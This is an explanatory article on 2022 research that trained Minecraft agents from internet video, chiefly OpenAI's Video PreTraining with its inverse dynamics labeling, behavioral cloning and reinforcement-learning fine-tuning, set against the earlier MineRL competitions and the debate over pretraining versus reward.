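# Learning Minecraft from internet video in 2022: Video PreTraining, MineDojo, and the merging of pretraining with reinforcement learning

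## Two routes to general AI, and why Minecraft tested both

In June 2022 two research groups published methods for training software agents to play the video game Minecraft, both using video that human players had posted online. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya et al., 2022), from OpenAI, trained a neural network to imitate the players. *MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang et al., 2022), from NVIDIA and several universities, used narrated videos to score how well an agent was carrying out an instruction.

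Researchers at the time disagreed about how to reach general AI, meaning a system competent across many kinds of task. Some expected it to come from pretraining, a first, broad stage of training on a very large dataset. Others expected it to come from reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Minecraft could test both approaches because it offered a huge stock of recorded human play for pretraining and tasks long enough to defeat most RL agents.

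### Two ways to learn to chop a tree

An agent in Minecraft stands in front of a tree and has to collect a log. Twenty times a second, it receives an image of the screen and chooses an action, meaning which keys to press and how far to move the mouse. Its policy, written $\pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$, is the function that assigns a probability to each action based on what the agent has seen so far. Here $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

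In RL the designer attaches a reward to some event, say one point when a log enters the inventory. The agent acts, and the algorithm makes actions that led to reward more probable. The agent doesn't need to be shown how to chop, but it has to get a log by chance before there is anything to reinforce. Breaking a log out of a tree takes about three seconds, or 60 attack actions in a row. Baker and colleagues put a random policy's chance of managing this at 1 in $2^{60}$, which treats "attack" as a coin flip on every frame. On that assumption, an agent that never looked away from the tree would wait, on average, about 3.7 billion years of game time for its first log. Researchers call this a hard-exploration problem, meaning one where random behavior almost never reaches a reward.

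Behavioral cloning (BC) skips the search. Someone records the screen and key presses of a person chopping trees, and training raises the probability that the policy gives to each action the person took, by minimizing $-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$. The policy learns to hold down the attack button in front of a tree because people do. No reward enters the calculation, so the policy copies bad play as well as good.

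### The bet on prediction

Language models had shown the value of pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-3, announced in May 2020, solely to predict the next word of internet text, yet the model could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams when a user gave it a few examples. In this kind of training, called self-supervised learning, the model predicts part of the data from the rest, so nobody has to label anything. A developer can then adapt the pretrained model to a particular job with a smaller amount of further training, or fine-tuning.

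Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay written in response to GPT-3, gave the boldest reading of this result. The strong form of the hypothesis holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. The essay argues that human writing and video reflect logic, causality and object permanence, so a model has to learn these to predict such data well enough.

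Branwen described a language model's progress in bits per character, a measure of how badly it predicts text. An untrained model starts at 8 bits. Learning letter frequencies lowers the figure to around 5, and learning a vocabulary lowers it to 3 or 4. Near 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. People doing the same task reach about 0.7. According to Branwen, a good model near that level does worse than a person only on the rare passages that require common sense or a grasp of someone's motives. For example, predicting that ice cream will melt in the freezer would raise the model's bits per character.

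Branwen also set out reasons to doubt this. The argument shows that a perfect predictor would have to be intelligent, but not that a model anyone could afford to train would be. There might not be enough text in the world, or models might spend their capacity on surface detail. GPT-3 tipped the balance because its error kept falling with size, roughly along the curve of smaller models.

Yann LeCun, then at Facebook and New York University, had reached a similar ranking of methods by another path. At a conference in 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabeled data, was the bulk, supervised learning the icing and RL the cherry. He later replaced unsupervised learning with self-supervised learning in the comparison, the AI news site Synced (2019) reported. He based the ranking on how much information each method gives the machine.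 In his slides *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning*, LeCun (2019) estimated that "pure" RL provides a few bits for some samples, human-supplied labels provide 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and predicting missing parts of the input, such as future video frames, provides millions. He linked this to learning speed, since RL needed the equivalent of 83 hours of play to reach a level on Atari games that people reach in 15 minutes. That is tolerable in a simulator that runs faster than real time, but a robot or a car in the real world can't speed up its practice this way.

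LeCun was less sure than Branwen that existing methods would scale. He thought that filling in blanks worked very well for text but only "so-so" for images. Video has many possible futures, and a network that can make only one prediction tends to produce a blurry average of them. He wanted predictive models that could represent several futures and that an agent could use for planning.

### The bet on reward

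Silver, Singh and two colleagues at DeepMind put the other position in its most general form in *Reward is enough* (2021). They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving one end, which is to maximize the reward of an agent acting in its environment. Their standard example is a squirrel. To keep hunger down, it must recognize good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember the places and mislead rivals. Nobody has to specify perception, memory and social intelligence as separate goals, because the squirrel needs all of them to keep itself fed in a complex enough world. The researchers thought the choice of reward might hardly matter. Even a point for each round pebble collected could push a capable agent toward understanding tides, using tools and persuading people to help.

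Besides this hypothesis about what intelligence is for, the paper makes a separate conjecture about how to build it. It proposes that a powerful RL agent, learning by trial and error in a rich environment, would in practice develop general intelligence. Its main evidence is AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program. AlphaZero received a reward of zero until the end of a game and then plus or minus one, and from this it learned openings, tactics and endgames that earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

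Silver and colleagues also argued that prediction is not enough by itself. Learning to predict observations may help an agent understand its experience, but it supplies no "principle for action selection". Imitating people is limited too, because a fixed dataset mostly helps with problems that somebody in the data has already solved. For example, a large collection of squirrel videos is unlikely to show how to build a machine that harvests nuts.

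The conjecture's weak point is that Silver and colleagues offered no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and the Minecraft log shows how much can be needed. *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2023), a published reply, disputes the hypothesis itself, arguing that intelligence involves weighing several conflicting objectives, which a single number handles poorly.

Both camps saw a use for the other's method, but they disagreed about which kind of learning would contribute most. LeCun's cake analogy included reinforcement learning as the cherry, a small part of the whole. Branwen speculated about using a large pretrained model as the backbone of an RL agent that plans. In a follow-up written in May 2022, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he suggested that RL agents might soon become general-purpose products that users fine-tune to their own tasks. Silver and colleagues accepted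 that an agent could learn faster by predicting observations or by watching others.

### From a log to a diamond pickaxe

Minecraft is a first-person game set in a world of blocks, generated anew for each game. Players dig up materials, turn them into tools and build things. The game has no score to maximize and no story to follow, as Fan and colleagues point out, so a researcher can define almost any goal inside it. But players must obtain materials in a strict order, because each one requires a tool made from earlier materials. Making a diamond pickaxe became the standard test of whether an agent could complete a long task.

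The MineRL competitions, a yearly contest that began in 2019, awarded points for the first time an agent obtained each item on this route in an episode:

| Item | How a player gets it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Hit a tree | 1 |
| Planks | Craft from logs | 2 |
| Stick | Craft from planks | 4 |
| Crafting table | Craft from planks | 4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | Craft at the table from planks and sticks | 8 |
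| Stone | Mine with a wooden pickaxe | 16 |
| Furnace | Craft at the table from stone | 32 |
| Stone pickaxe | Craft at the table from stone and sticks | 32 |
| Iron ore | Mine with a stone pickaxe | 64 |
| Iron ingot | Smelt ore in the furnace | 128 |
| Iron pickaxe | Craft at the table from ingots and sticks | 256 |
| Diamond | Mine deep underground with an iron pickaxe | 1,024 |
| Diamond pickaxe | Craft at the table from diamonds and sticks | None: the contest stopped at the diamond |

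Baker and colleagues timed proficient players on parts of this route. The median player had a crafting table after 50 seconds, or about 970 actions, and stone tools after 2.3 minutes. A diamond pickaxe usually took more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. A player can lose everything on the way by dying or dropping a tool.

They chose Minecraft partly for its difficulty. They also chose it because it is open-ended, which they thought made it a better stand-in for practical work such as using a computer, and because many videos of it were available. The game has more than 100 million active players and is among the most streamed on YouTube.

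### The MineRL competitions

Before 2022, the best public record of what agents could do in Minecraft came from the MineRL competition. The organizers gave entrants a dataset of human play and asked for an agent that could find a diamond within 15 minutes of game time. In their proposal, *The MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, Guss, Codel and colleagues (2019) called it practically impossible to find one by naive random exploration. They also wanted to discourage brute force, so they limited each entry to 8 million frames of training, or about 110 hours of play, whereas OpenAI's agent for the game Dota 2 had used more than 11,000 years.

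The controls were much easier than a human player's. A person crafts a pickaxe by opening a menu and dragging items into the right slots with the mouse, while a MineRL agent picked a single "craft" action. Even so, none of the 662 submissions in 2019 found a diamond, though the best came within a step or two. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) shows that all of the top nine teams cut the list of available actions further, and that seven of them used the human data. The third-placed team first trained its networks to predict the recorded human actions and then refined them with RL. VPT later made this sequence famous, using internet video in place of a small labeled dataset.

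In 2020 the organizers disguised the actions and inventory data as meaningless vectors of numbers, so that entrants could not hand-code rules about Minecraft. Ninety-five teams took part. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) again reported no diamonds. The organizers later disqualified the team with the top score, 72.51, for breaking the rules, which left a best score of 39.55. For comparison, an agent that made a furnace and a stone pickaxe in every episode and then stopped would score 99.

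The first diamonds came in 2021, after the organizers added an "intro" track with no limits on training or on hand-written behavior. The winning entry, described in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022), found a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes. Its makers replaced the controls with 20 actions of their own design, blocked some of them when they made no sense, wrote a more detailed reward and trained with RL on 625 million frames. The runner-up hard-coded nearly everything except tree-chopping and found diamonds in about 10% of runs. On the research track, where the old restrictions still applied, the best score was 76.97. The third-placed research team fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, to imitate Minecraft players, and found that it learned faster than a similar network starting from random weights. The team's entry scored only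 14.35, which Kanervisto and colleagues attributed partly to the scarcity of demonstrations.

Before 2022, agents found diamonds fairly often when engineers built much of the solution into the controls and the reward, and almost never otherwise. Baker and colleagues later wrote that earlier agents found diamonds in roughly 0.1% of 15-minute attempts, always with simplified controls, but that figure comes from two research systems and leaves out the intro track.

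### Video without keystrokes

The obvious remedy for scarce demonstrations was to take them from the internet, the source of language models' training text. A language model outputs words and is trained on words, so every web page already contains the correct answer at every position. A Minecraft agent outputs key presses and mouse movements, but a YouTube video of a tree breaking apart doesn't record which keys the player pressed, and BC needs that record. A network could still learn to predict the next frame, but the objection from Silver and colleagues would apply, because knowing what tends to happen next does not tell the agent which button to press.

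A few games don't have this problem, because online platforms for chess, Go and StarCraft log every move. MineRL got its labels from volunteers who installed a plugin that recorded their play. They produced a little over 60 million frames, or about 830 hours at 20 frames a second. Baker and colleagues gathered around 70,000 hours of usable web video, and estimated that paying people to record that much labeled play would have cost millions of dollars.

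The two 2022 projects dealt with the missing key presses differently. VPT used a second model to guess them, while MineDojo did without them and turned the narration into a reward. Both then trained agents with RL, so each project used part of what each camp had favored. The question is whether agent training was adopting the pretraining method of language models, whether one approach had beaten the other, or whether the projects only scaled up a combination that game-playing systems already used.

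## Learning to act from unlabeled video: the VPT behavioral prior

The web video didn't include players' key presses, so Baker and colleagues paid people to play Minecraft and recorded both the video and the players' inputs. They used the recordings to train an inverse dynamics model (IDM), a network that infers the action a player took at a given moment in a video from the frames before and after it. They then used the IDM to infer the key presses and mouse movements in the web video, and trained a second network by BC to take those actions.

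The VPT paper calls this second network a foundation model, meaning a broadly pretrained model that developers can adapt to many tasks. It also calls the network a behavioral prior, because an agent can use it to pick plausible actions before receiving any reward. The method relies on the assumption that it is much easier to work out what a player did than to predict what a player will do. If that holds, a small paid dataset can make a much larger free one usable.

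### Finding clean video

The team searched the web for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and dropped videos whose titles or descriptions mentioned consoles, multiplayer games, time lapses or modified versions of Minecraft. This left about 270,000 hours of video, much of which still didn't match what an agent would see. A streamer's face or a channel logo often covered part of the screen, and some videos showed game modes other than "survival", the only mode the team wanted. In survival mode, players start with nothing and have to gather or craft every item.

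To find usable footage, the team had five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk label 8,800 still images as clean survival play, survival play with something overlaid, or neither, for about $320. The team then ran each image through CLIP, an OpenAI model pretrained on captioned pictures, which turns an image into a list of numbers describing its content, and trained a small classifier to recognize clean frames from those numbers. They applied the classifier to three frames per second of video, kept videos in which at least 80% of those frames were classified as clean, and extracted the clean stretches that lasted at least five seconds. This left about 70,000 hours of video, or roughly eight years of continuous play.

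Baker and colleagues filtered the video mainly to save computation. They thought a large enough model with enough computing power would probably have handled the unfiltered video too.

### Labeling actions after the fact

The recordings came from freelancers the team hired through Upwork at $20 an hour. Most of the time they just played survival mode as they normally would, though the team asked some to focus on chopping trees. The team trained the IDM on 1,962 hours of this play.

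The labeling model has about 0.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights). It reads 128 frames at once, or 6.4 seconds of play, and outputs an action for each frame. Its first layer blends each frame with the two before it and the two after it, and later layers can draw on any frame in the clip. Frames near the end of a clip have few later frames to draw on, so the team moved the window 64 frames at a time and kept only the predictions for the middle 64. Almost every pseudo-label (a label produced by a model, not a person) therefore draws on at least a second and a half of video on each side.

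The later frames help so much because they show the effects of the player's actions. Suppose a player has just collected a fourth log. She might chop another, open her inventory to make planks, or turn around because she heard a zombie. An imitator has to assign probabilities to all of these, and to do that well it has to infer her goal. The IDM also receives the frames that follow. If the inventory window is open in the next frame, she pressed E, and if the whole landscape has slid to the left, she moved the mouse to the right. The IDM has to learn how the game responds to the controls, which is much simpler than learning what people want to do in Minecraft.

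Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, split this advantage into two parts. One is that less is left to chance. If $s$ is the situation before an action $a$ and $s'$ the situation after it, then

$$H(a \mid s, s') \le H(a \mid s),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the action. Learning $s'$ can't increase that uncertainty, and usually reduces it. In one experiment the demonstrators crossed an empty grid by moving right or down at random, since either direction was equally good. With few labeled examples, BC did worse the more random the demonstrators were, while policies that learned from an IDM's labels suffered much less.

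The other part is that the IDM has a simpler rule to learn. In a maze, it can subtract the player's old position from the new one, and a change of $(1, 0)$ means "right". The same rule works in every corridor. An imitator has to learn the way out, so it has more to learn in a larger maze.

A good labeler also puts a limit on how bad the imitator can be. Write $\pi^*$ for the demonstrator's policy, $h^*$ for a perfect labeler and $\hat h$ for the trained one, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy cloned from the labels of $\hat h$. Morin and colleagues prove that, with unlimited unlabeled video and a large enough policy network,

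$$\mathbb{E}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h^* \,\|\, \hat h).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. On average, the imitator differs from the demonstrator no more than the labeler differs from perfect labeling. This average covers only situations that demonstrators encountered, so the guarantee does not extend to an agent that reaches any other situation.

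An IDM helps much more in some games than in others. On Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games, Morin and colleagues found that IDM labeling beat BC by a wide margin in nine games and brought little or no gain in the rest. The advantage tended to be larger in games where the character moves only when the player presses a key, and smaller where momentum, gravity or moving platforms also move the character.

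In Minecraft, Baker and colleagues found the IDM about a hundred times more data-efficient than a BC model trained on the same recordings. On recordings held back from training, their best IDM predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement ($R^2 = 0.97$).

Those scores probably overstate somewhat how accurately the IDM labels web video. The test recordings came from the same recorder and the same version of the game as the training data, whereas people who post videos online choose their own graphics settings. Nobody could measure the IDM's accuracy on web video directly, because those players' keypresses had not been recorded. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of models that predict how environments behave, warns that errors in inferred actions build up at the edges of the data. In Minecraft, that would mean unusual graphics and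 rarely performed activities.

### An older method, and the question of self-supervision

*Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) had already described the same sequence of training an IDM, using it to infer a demonstrator's actions, and then cloning those actions. It gave YouTube tutorials as an example of demonstrations that come without actions. Unlike in VPT, the IDM's training data came from the agent itself, which began by acting at random and recording what it did. Because the agent knew its own actions, it could learn how actions change the world without human help.

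They tested two versions. BCO(0) trains the IDM once, before the agent sees any demonstration. BCO(α) continues from there by letting the new policy act, adding the results to the IDM's training data, relabeling the demonstrations and repeating. Baker and colleagues called this work the closest to their own. They described it as training the IDM and the policy together, which is accurate only for BCO(α).

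The tests were small tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, reaching for a target with a simulated arm and making a four-legged "ant" run. The agent received a short list of measurements, such as positions, instead of images, and the demonstrators were other trained agents. Training the IDM took 1,000 random actions for the pole and 500,000 for the ant. In most of the tasks BCO(0) performed about as well as methods that were given the demonstrators' actions, although it did worse on the hill. The two rival methods that learned by acting in the environment needed at least 40 times as many interactions to match it.

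Random practice would cover little of Minecraft, because an agent that can't collect a log will never open a furnace, and an IDM trained without examples of furnace use can't label smelting in other people's videos. BCO(α) reduces the problem, since a better policy reaches new situations, but the IDM still improves only as fast as the policy explores. Baker and colleagues hired people, who reach most of the relevant parts of the game during normal play, so they needed to train the IDM only once. They also used far more video.

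This difference affects whether VPT counts as self-supervised learning, the kind that produced GPT-3. Torabi and colleagues reasonably called their agent's practice phase self-supervised, because the agent generated its own labels. VPT's IDM learned from the keystrokes of paid players. Software logged the keys automatically, so no one had to annotate the recordings by hand, but the information still came from outside the web videos. The frame classifier also needed 8,800 hand-labeled images.

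The policy's training looks much more like a language model's, since the policy learns to predict the next item in a sequence of human behavior. But VPT had to use the IDM to generate its labels, and where those labels were wrong, the policy learned to imitate the errors. In its announcement of VPT, OpenAI called the method "semi-supervised", meaning that a small labeled dataset helps a model learn from a large unlabeled one. That description seems right, because labeled video made up under 3% of the total hours.

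### Twenty decisions a second

VPT's agent used nearly the same mouse and keyboard controls as a person, at 20 actions a second, rather than the single "craft" action of the MineRL entries. The only thing it could not do was type in the recipe book's search box. These controls made exploration far harder, but they let the agent copy the play in the videos directly, without anyone having to translate it into a simplified set of moves. The agent saw the game as an image of 128 by 128 pixels, the smallest size at which Baker and colleagues found the menus legible.

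The controls consist of 20 keys and buttons plus the mouse. The team divided mouse movement along each axis into 11 bins. The bins are narrow for small movements, which matter for placing an item in a slot, and wide for the large movements used to look around.

The simplest policy chooses each key independently, so it can't represent habits that involve several keys. Suppose that in some situation half of all players walk forward while attacking and the other half step left while dropping an item. Such a policy can at best give each of the four keys a 50% chance, so it will often walk forward while dropping an item, which none of the players did. Treating every combination of keys and mouse movements as a single action would avoid this, but there would be $2^{20} \times 11^2$ combinations, or about 127 million. The last layer of the network alone would then need over 500 billion weights,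 about a thousand times as many as the whole model had.

The team's compromise was to leave out combinations that make no sense in the game. Walking forward and backward cancel out, so that pair of keys becomes one choice with three options, counting "neither". The same goes for left and right, and for sprinting and sneaking. The nine keys that select a tool become a choice with ten options. Use, drop, attack and jump stay as separate on-off switches, and a further switch says whether the mouse moves at all. Opening the inventory rules out everything else and counts as one extra action. The total is

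$$3^3 \times 10 \times 2^4 \times 2 + 1 = 8{,}641.$$

(Baker and colleagues print 8,461, apparently with two digits swapped.) When the mouse moves, a second output picks one of the $11^2 = 121$ possible movements. Policies using the two encodings crafted similar amounts, but the key-by-key policy stood idle much more often.

People press nothing and leave the mouse alone in 35% of frames, for example while they wait for something to finish or get a glass of water. Early versions of the policy did nothing far more of the time, often in over 95% of frames. One plausible reason is that when the screen hasn't changed for a while, the most likely next action is to do nothing, which tends to keep the screen unchanged. The team therefore deleted the idle frames from the training data, which made the policy craft more. The team later found that deleting only runs of three or more idle frames worked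 slightly better, but it had already trained its largest models by then.

### What the policy learned to do

The policy network has the same basic design as the IDM, except that it can't look ahead. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to minimize

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim p_{\mathrm{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T).$$

The left-hand side is the ordinary BC objective. On the right-hand side, the actions come from the IDM, which infers them from frames both before and after time $t$, while the policy has to predict them from the frames up to $t$. The largest policy had 0.5 billion parameters and went through the data 30 times, which took about nine days on 720 V100 GPUs. Training the IDM took four days on 32 newer GPUs, which Baker and colleagues called a negligible fraction of the total.

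They first tested the policy zero-shot, meaning without further training for any task, by letting it play 2,500 one-hour sessions in new worlds. Without having been rewarded for any particular behavior, it chopped trees, made planks from the logs and sometimes made a crafting table. It also swam, hunted animals, ate what it found, looted chests in villages and climbed by "pillar jumping", which means repeatedly jumping and placing a block underfoot.

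It was nevertheless a poor player. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, or about one every five hours, while the contractors made 5.44. It got no further toward a pickaxe. *Agentic World Modeling* credits VPT with learning to mine diamonds from passive observation alone, but that is a mistake, since the agent reached diamonds only after RL. Part of the gap between the policy and the contractors may come from the videos themselves. Many of them show the middle of a long series, when the player made a crafting table many episodes ago, and the policy had no way of being told that a table was now wanted. (An experiment with video captions made it only weakly steerable.)

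A short memory may also have limited it. *Interpretability in Action*, an analysis of a VPT agent further trained to get a diamond pickaxe, found that the agent has about six seconds of memory and attends to the last four frames and a few earlier key frames. Such an agent can finish a movement it has started, but for anything longer it has to rely on what is on the screen, such as the items it is carrying.

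Baker and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy with more BC on two narrower datasets. The first was a subset of about 3,000 hours of the web video, still labeled by the IDM, in which the title or description suggested that the player was starting a new world. For the second, contractors spent about 420 hours building simple houses in new worlds, with a limit of ten minutes per house, while the recorder logged their real actions. The table shows how many times more of each item the policy produced after fine-tuning than before.

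| | Early-game web video | House building by contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 4.3× | 7× |
| Planks | 6.1× | 59× |
| Crafting tables | 2.5× | 213× |
| All crafting | 5.5× | 59× |
| New items | None | Wooden and stone tools |

The jump to stone tools is the more important result, because a proficient player needs about 2,790 actions to make them. If the factor of 213 applies to the earlier rate of 0.19 per hour, the fine-tuned policy made about 40 crafting tables an hour, more than seven times as many as the contractors made in normal play. A player rarely needs more than a few. Most likely, the policy kept repeating the first minutes of a house-building session, in which contractors typically made a table and then tools. The figure shows that fine-tuning dramatically changed the policy's behavior, but it is a weaker measure of how well the policy played.

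The house-building recordings had true labels, covered a narrower task, and came from the same game engine as the test, so the graphics matched. Any of these could explain why this data helped so much more, and the experiment did not separate them.

The experiment does establish that pretraining mattered. A network trained from random weights on the house-building data alone did far worse than one that had first learned from web video. The benefit kept growing throughout pretraining. Although the policy's zero-shot play stopped improving about a third of the way through, versions saved later still did better after fine-tuning.

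### How much video, and how many labels

Baker and colleagues next tested whether they had needed the web video, since they could have trained a policy directly on the contractor recordings. They trained policies on between 1 and 70,000 hours of data. Policies with up to 1,000 hours learned from contractor recordings with true labels, and those with 5,000 hours or more learned from web video labeled by the IDM. Without fine-tuning, only policies trained on more than 5,000 hours began to make crafting tables. After fine-tuning on house building, the policy trained on all 70,000 hours made crafting tables and wooden tools at rates orders of magnitude higher than those trained on the small datasets, and it was the only one to make stone tools.

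To save computation, the team used a network of 71 million parameters for every amount of data except the largest, where it used the full 0.5-billion-parameter model. The most interesting result, the stone tools, appeared when both the data and the network had grown, so the comparison doesn't show which was responsible. The broader trend still looks sound. The contractor recordings had accurate labels and the same graphics as the test, which if anything favored the small datasets, yet the models trained on them performed worse.

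But that result leaves open how best to use recorded play. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that a later agent, Dreamer 4, learned from the contractor recordings and substantially outperformed VPT's imitation-only policy while using a hundredth of the data.

In a separate test, the team examined how good the IDM had to be. They trained IDMs on different amounts of contractor play, used each one to label the early-game videos, and trained a new policy on each set of labels. When the IDM had learned from less than 10 hours of play, the resulting policy crafted nothing. Policies made crafting tables once the IDM had 50 hours, and improved little or not at all beyond 100 hours.

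At $20 an hour, 100 hours of contractor play cost $2,000. The team spent about $90,000 on all the contractor play behind the published results, including about $40,000 on the labels used to train its IDM. Baker and colleagues concluded that they could probably have achieved most of their results with $2,000 worth of labels, apart from those that used the house-building data, which cost another $8,000.

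This is a reasonable guess, but they tested it only on the opening minutes of the game. Smelting iron and mining diamonds are much rarer in any 100 hours of play than chopping and crafting, and an IDM trained on few examples of them might label them badly. The team never repeated the full pipeline with the cheaper IDM. The saving would also have been small compared with the cost of computation, since nine days on 720 GPUs comes to about 155,000 GPU-hours.

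Some later projects avoided pseudo-labels by getting the real actions. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024), from Microsoft, used 8.6 years of play from the team combat game *Bleeding Edge*, compiled with the developer's help. That is about 75,000 hours, slightly more than VPT's web video, and it includes the controller actions. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) released over 8,300 hours of recorded human play and a model that is competitive with human players in a variety of 3D games and runs in real time on a consumer GPU. An IDM is therefore most useful where video is plentiful but researchers can't get recorded actions from a game company or afford to collect them.

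### Model size, loss and quality of play

The loss, the number that training minimizes, was an unreliable guide to whether VPT was improving. Baker and colleagues wrote that this often made progress "slow and hard-won". Developers of language models can track progress by the loss, because those models generally get better as it falls.

The policy's loss on web video fell steadily throughout training, but its loss on the contractor recordings, which it had never trained on, began to rise after seven passes through the data. Its play in the game did not deteriorate, and its performance after fine-tuning kept improving, even though such a rise is normally a sign that a policy is getting worse at anything unlike its training set.

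The effect of model size was also puzzling. The team compared networks of 71 million, 248 million and 0.5 billion parameters. The largest predicted web video best, but the smallest played best zero-shot and even made a few wooden tools, which the largest never did. After fine-tuning on house building, the largest model played best and the smallest worst.

Baker and colleagues suspected that the cause was a difference in graphics. A large network has the capacity to learn the visual peculiarities of web video, which could hurt its performance in the plainer-looking test environment. A little training on recordings from that environment would correct this and let the large network benefit from its better knowledge of Minecraft. In support, they found that a few steps of fine-tuning on house building lowered every model's loss on the other contractor recordings, and that the largest model then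 had the lowest loss. They described the evidence as "not conclusive".

Pearce and colleagues offer a different explanation for reports of a weak link between loss and performance. They argue that these reports come from experiments that reuse a fixed dataset many times, so that the network partly memorizes it. They reanalyzed earlier results from Atari games and the dungeon game NetHack, in which the networks never saw the same example twice, and found that lower loss correlated almost perfectly with higher scores, with correlations stronger than −0.94. In their own experiments, which used BC with a network similar to VPT's, loss also fell smoothly as computation increased, as it does in language models.

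VPT made 30 passes through the same video, which fits that account but can't fully explain the result. Memorization should have raised the loss on held-out web video, and that loss kept falling. The Atari and NetHack agents also played in the same environments that had supplied their data, while VPT learned from recordings of other people's screens and was tested in an environment that looked different. The difference in graphics therefore remains the more convincing explanation for VPT.

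A weakness of all these comparisons is that Baker and colleagues, because of the cost, ran each training only once, for the IDM and the BC policies as well as for the later RL. They argued that deep learning results tend to vary little between runs and that their tests at many dataset sizes show consistent trends. This argument is fair for the effect of data, where the differences span orders of magnitude, but weaker for the effect of model size. The model-size comparison uses only three networks, and the largest also trained for twice as many passes as the others. Averaging over 2,500 episodes removes luck in the game, but it can't show whether a second training run would have ranked the three networks in the same order.

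## Reinforcement learning that starts from the prior

Imitation alone took VPT as far as stone tools. To get the agent to a diamond pickaxe, Baker and colleagues used RL, starting from an imitation-trained policy, which they expected to make exploration easier. They used the 248-million-parameter version of the network to save computation.

### What a rough habit is worth

A prior can greatly improve an agent's odds of collecting a log, which takes 60 attacks in a row. A policy that attacks on each frame with probability 1/2 has a 1 in $2^{60}$ chance of doing this. An agent that attacks on 90% of frames when it faces a tree succeeds about once in 550 tries, since $0.9^{60} \approx 0.0018$, and one that attacks on 99% succeeds more than half the time. So even a policy that crudely imitates the human habit of attacking trees collects enough logs for RL to reinforce the behavior.

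The usual aid to exploration, an entropy bonus, works against this habit. Many RL algorithms include this small reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out, so that the agent keeps trying different actions until it finds some that earn reward. This is effective when there are few actions or frequent rewards. In VPT's action space, a policy that spreads its probability evenly presses attack on half of all frames and moves the mouse on half of them, often away from the tree. The bonus therefore pushes the agent back toward acting at random. Baker and colleagues wanted the agent to do what a human player would probably do until it had a reason to prefer one action over another.

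### Forty points for a pickaxe

Each episode lasted 10 minutes, or 12,000 actions, in a new world. If the agent died, it dropped everything it was carrying and reappeared near its original starting point, as a human player would, and the episode continued.

The team wrote the reward by hand, working backward from the diamond pickaxe through everything a player needs to make one. They then added coal and torches, which they thought would be useful underground, and a few spare logs. For items that players need in bulk, the agent earns a fraction of a point each, up to a limit, so it has less reason to hoard planks instead of making a crafting table. The running total in the table assumes that the agent has collected the full amount of everything above.

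| Item | Number that earns reward | Points each | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 2 |
| Stick | 16 | 1/16 | 3 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 10 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 12 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 16 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 | 20 |
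| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 24 |
| Diamond | No limit | 8/3 | 32, with three diamonds |
| Diamond pickaxe | No limit | 8 | 40, with one pickaxe |

One complete sequence is therefore worth about 40 points, and an agent that gets as far as the iron pickaxe has about 24.

Even with all these rewards, an agent can take thousands of actions without receiving one, and the quickest way to get one reward can make the next harder to get. An agent that has just made a wooden pickaxe gets cobblestone fastest by digging straight down, but this leaves its crafting table on the surface, and it needs the table to make a stone pickaxe. Picking up the table first is a better plan, even though it delays the cobblestone by a few seconds.

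### Learning from the points

The team trained the agent with phasic policy gradient, a refinement of the widely used RL algorithm proximal policy optimization. Both algorithms train a value function, an extra output of the network that predicts how much reward the agent will collect from then on. After the agent plays for a while, the algorithm compares the reward collected with the prediction, and makes actions more probable if they led to more reward than predicted and less probable if they led to less. It also limits the size of each update so that one lucky stretch of play doesn't damage the policy.

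The value function can learn from the same play several times, but a policy that does this tends to overfit. Phasic policy gradient therefore alternates between two phases. In the "wake" phase, it updates both the policy and the value function, using each piece of play at most once. In the "sleep" phase, it reuses the recorded play to improve the value function while keeping the policy's action probabilities nearly unchanged. The value function was new, since imitation had not taught the network to predict reward. The team set its initial weights to zero because random weights seemed to cause destructive updates early in training.

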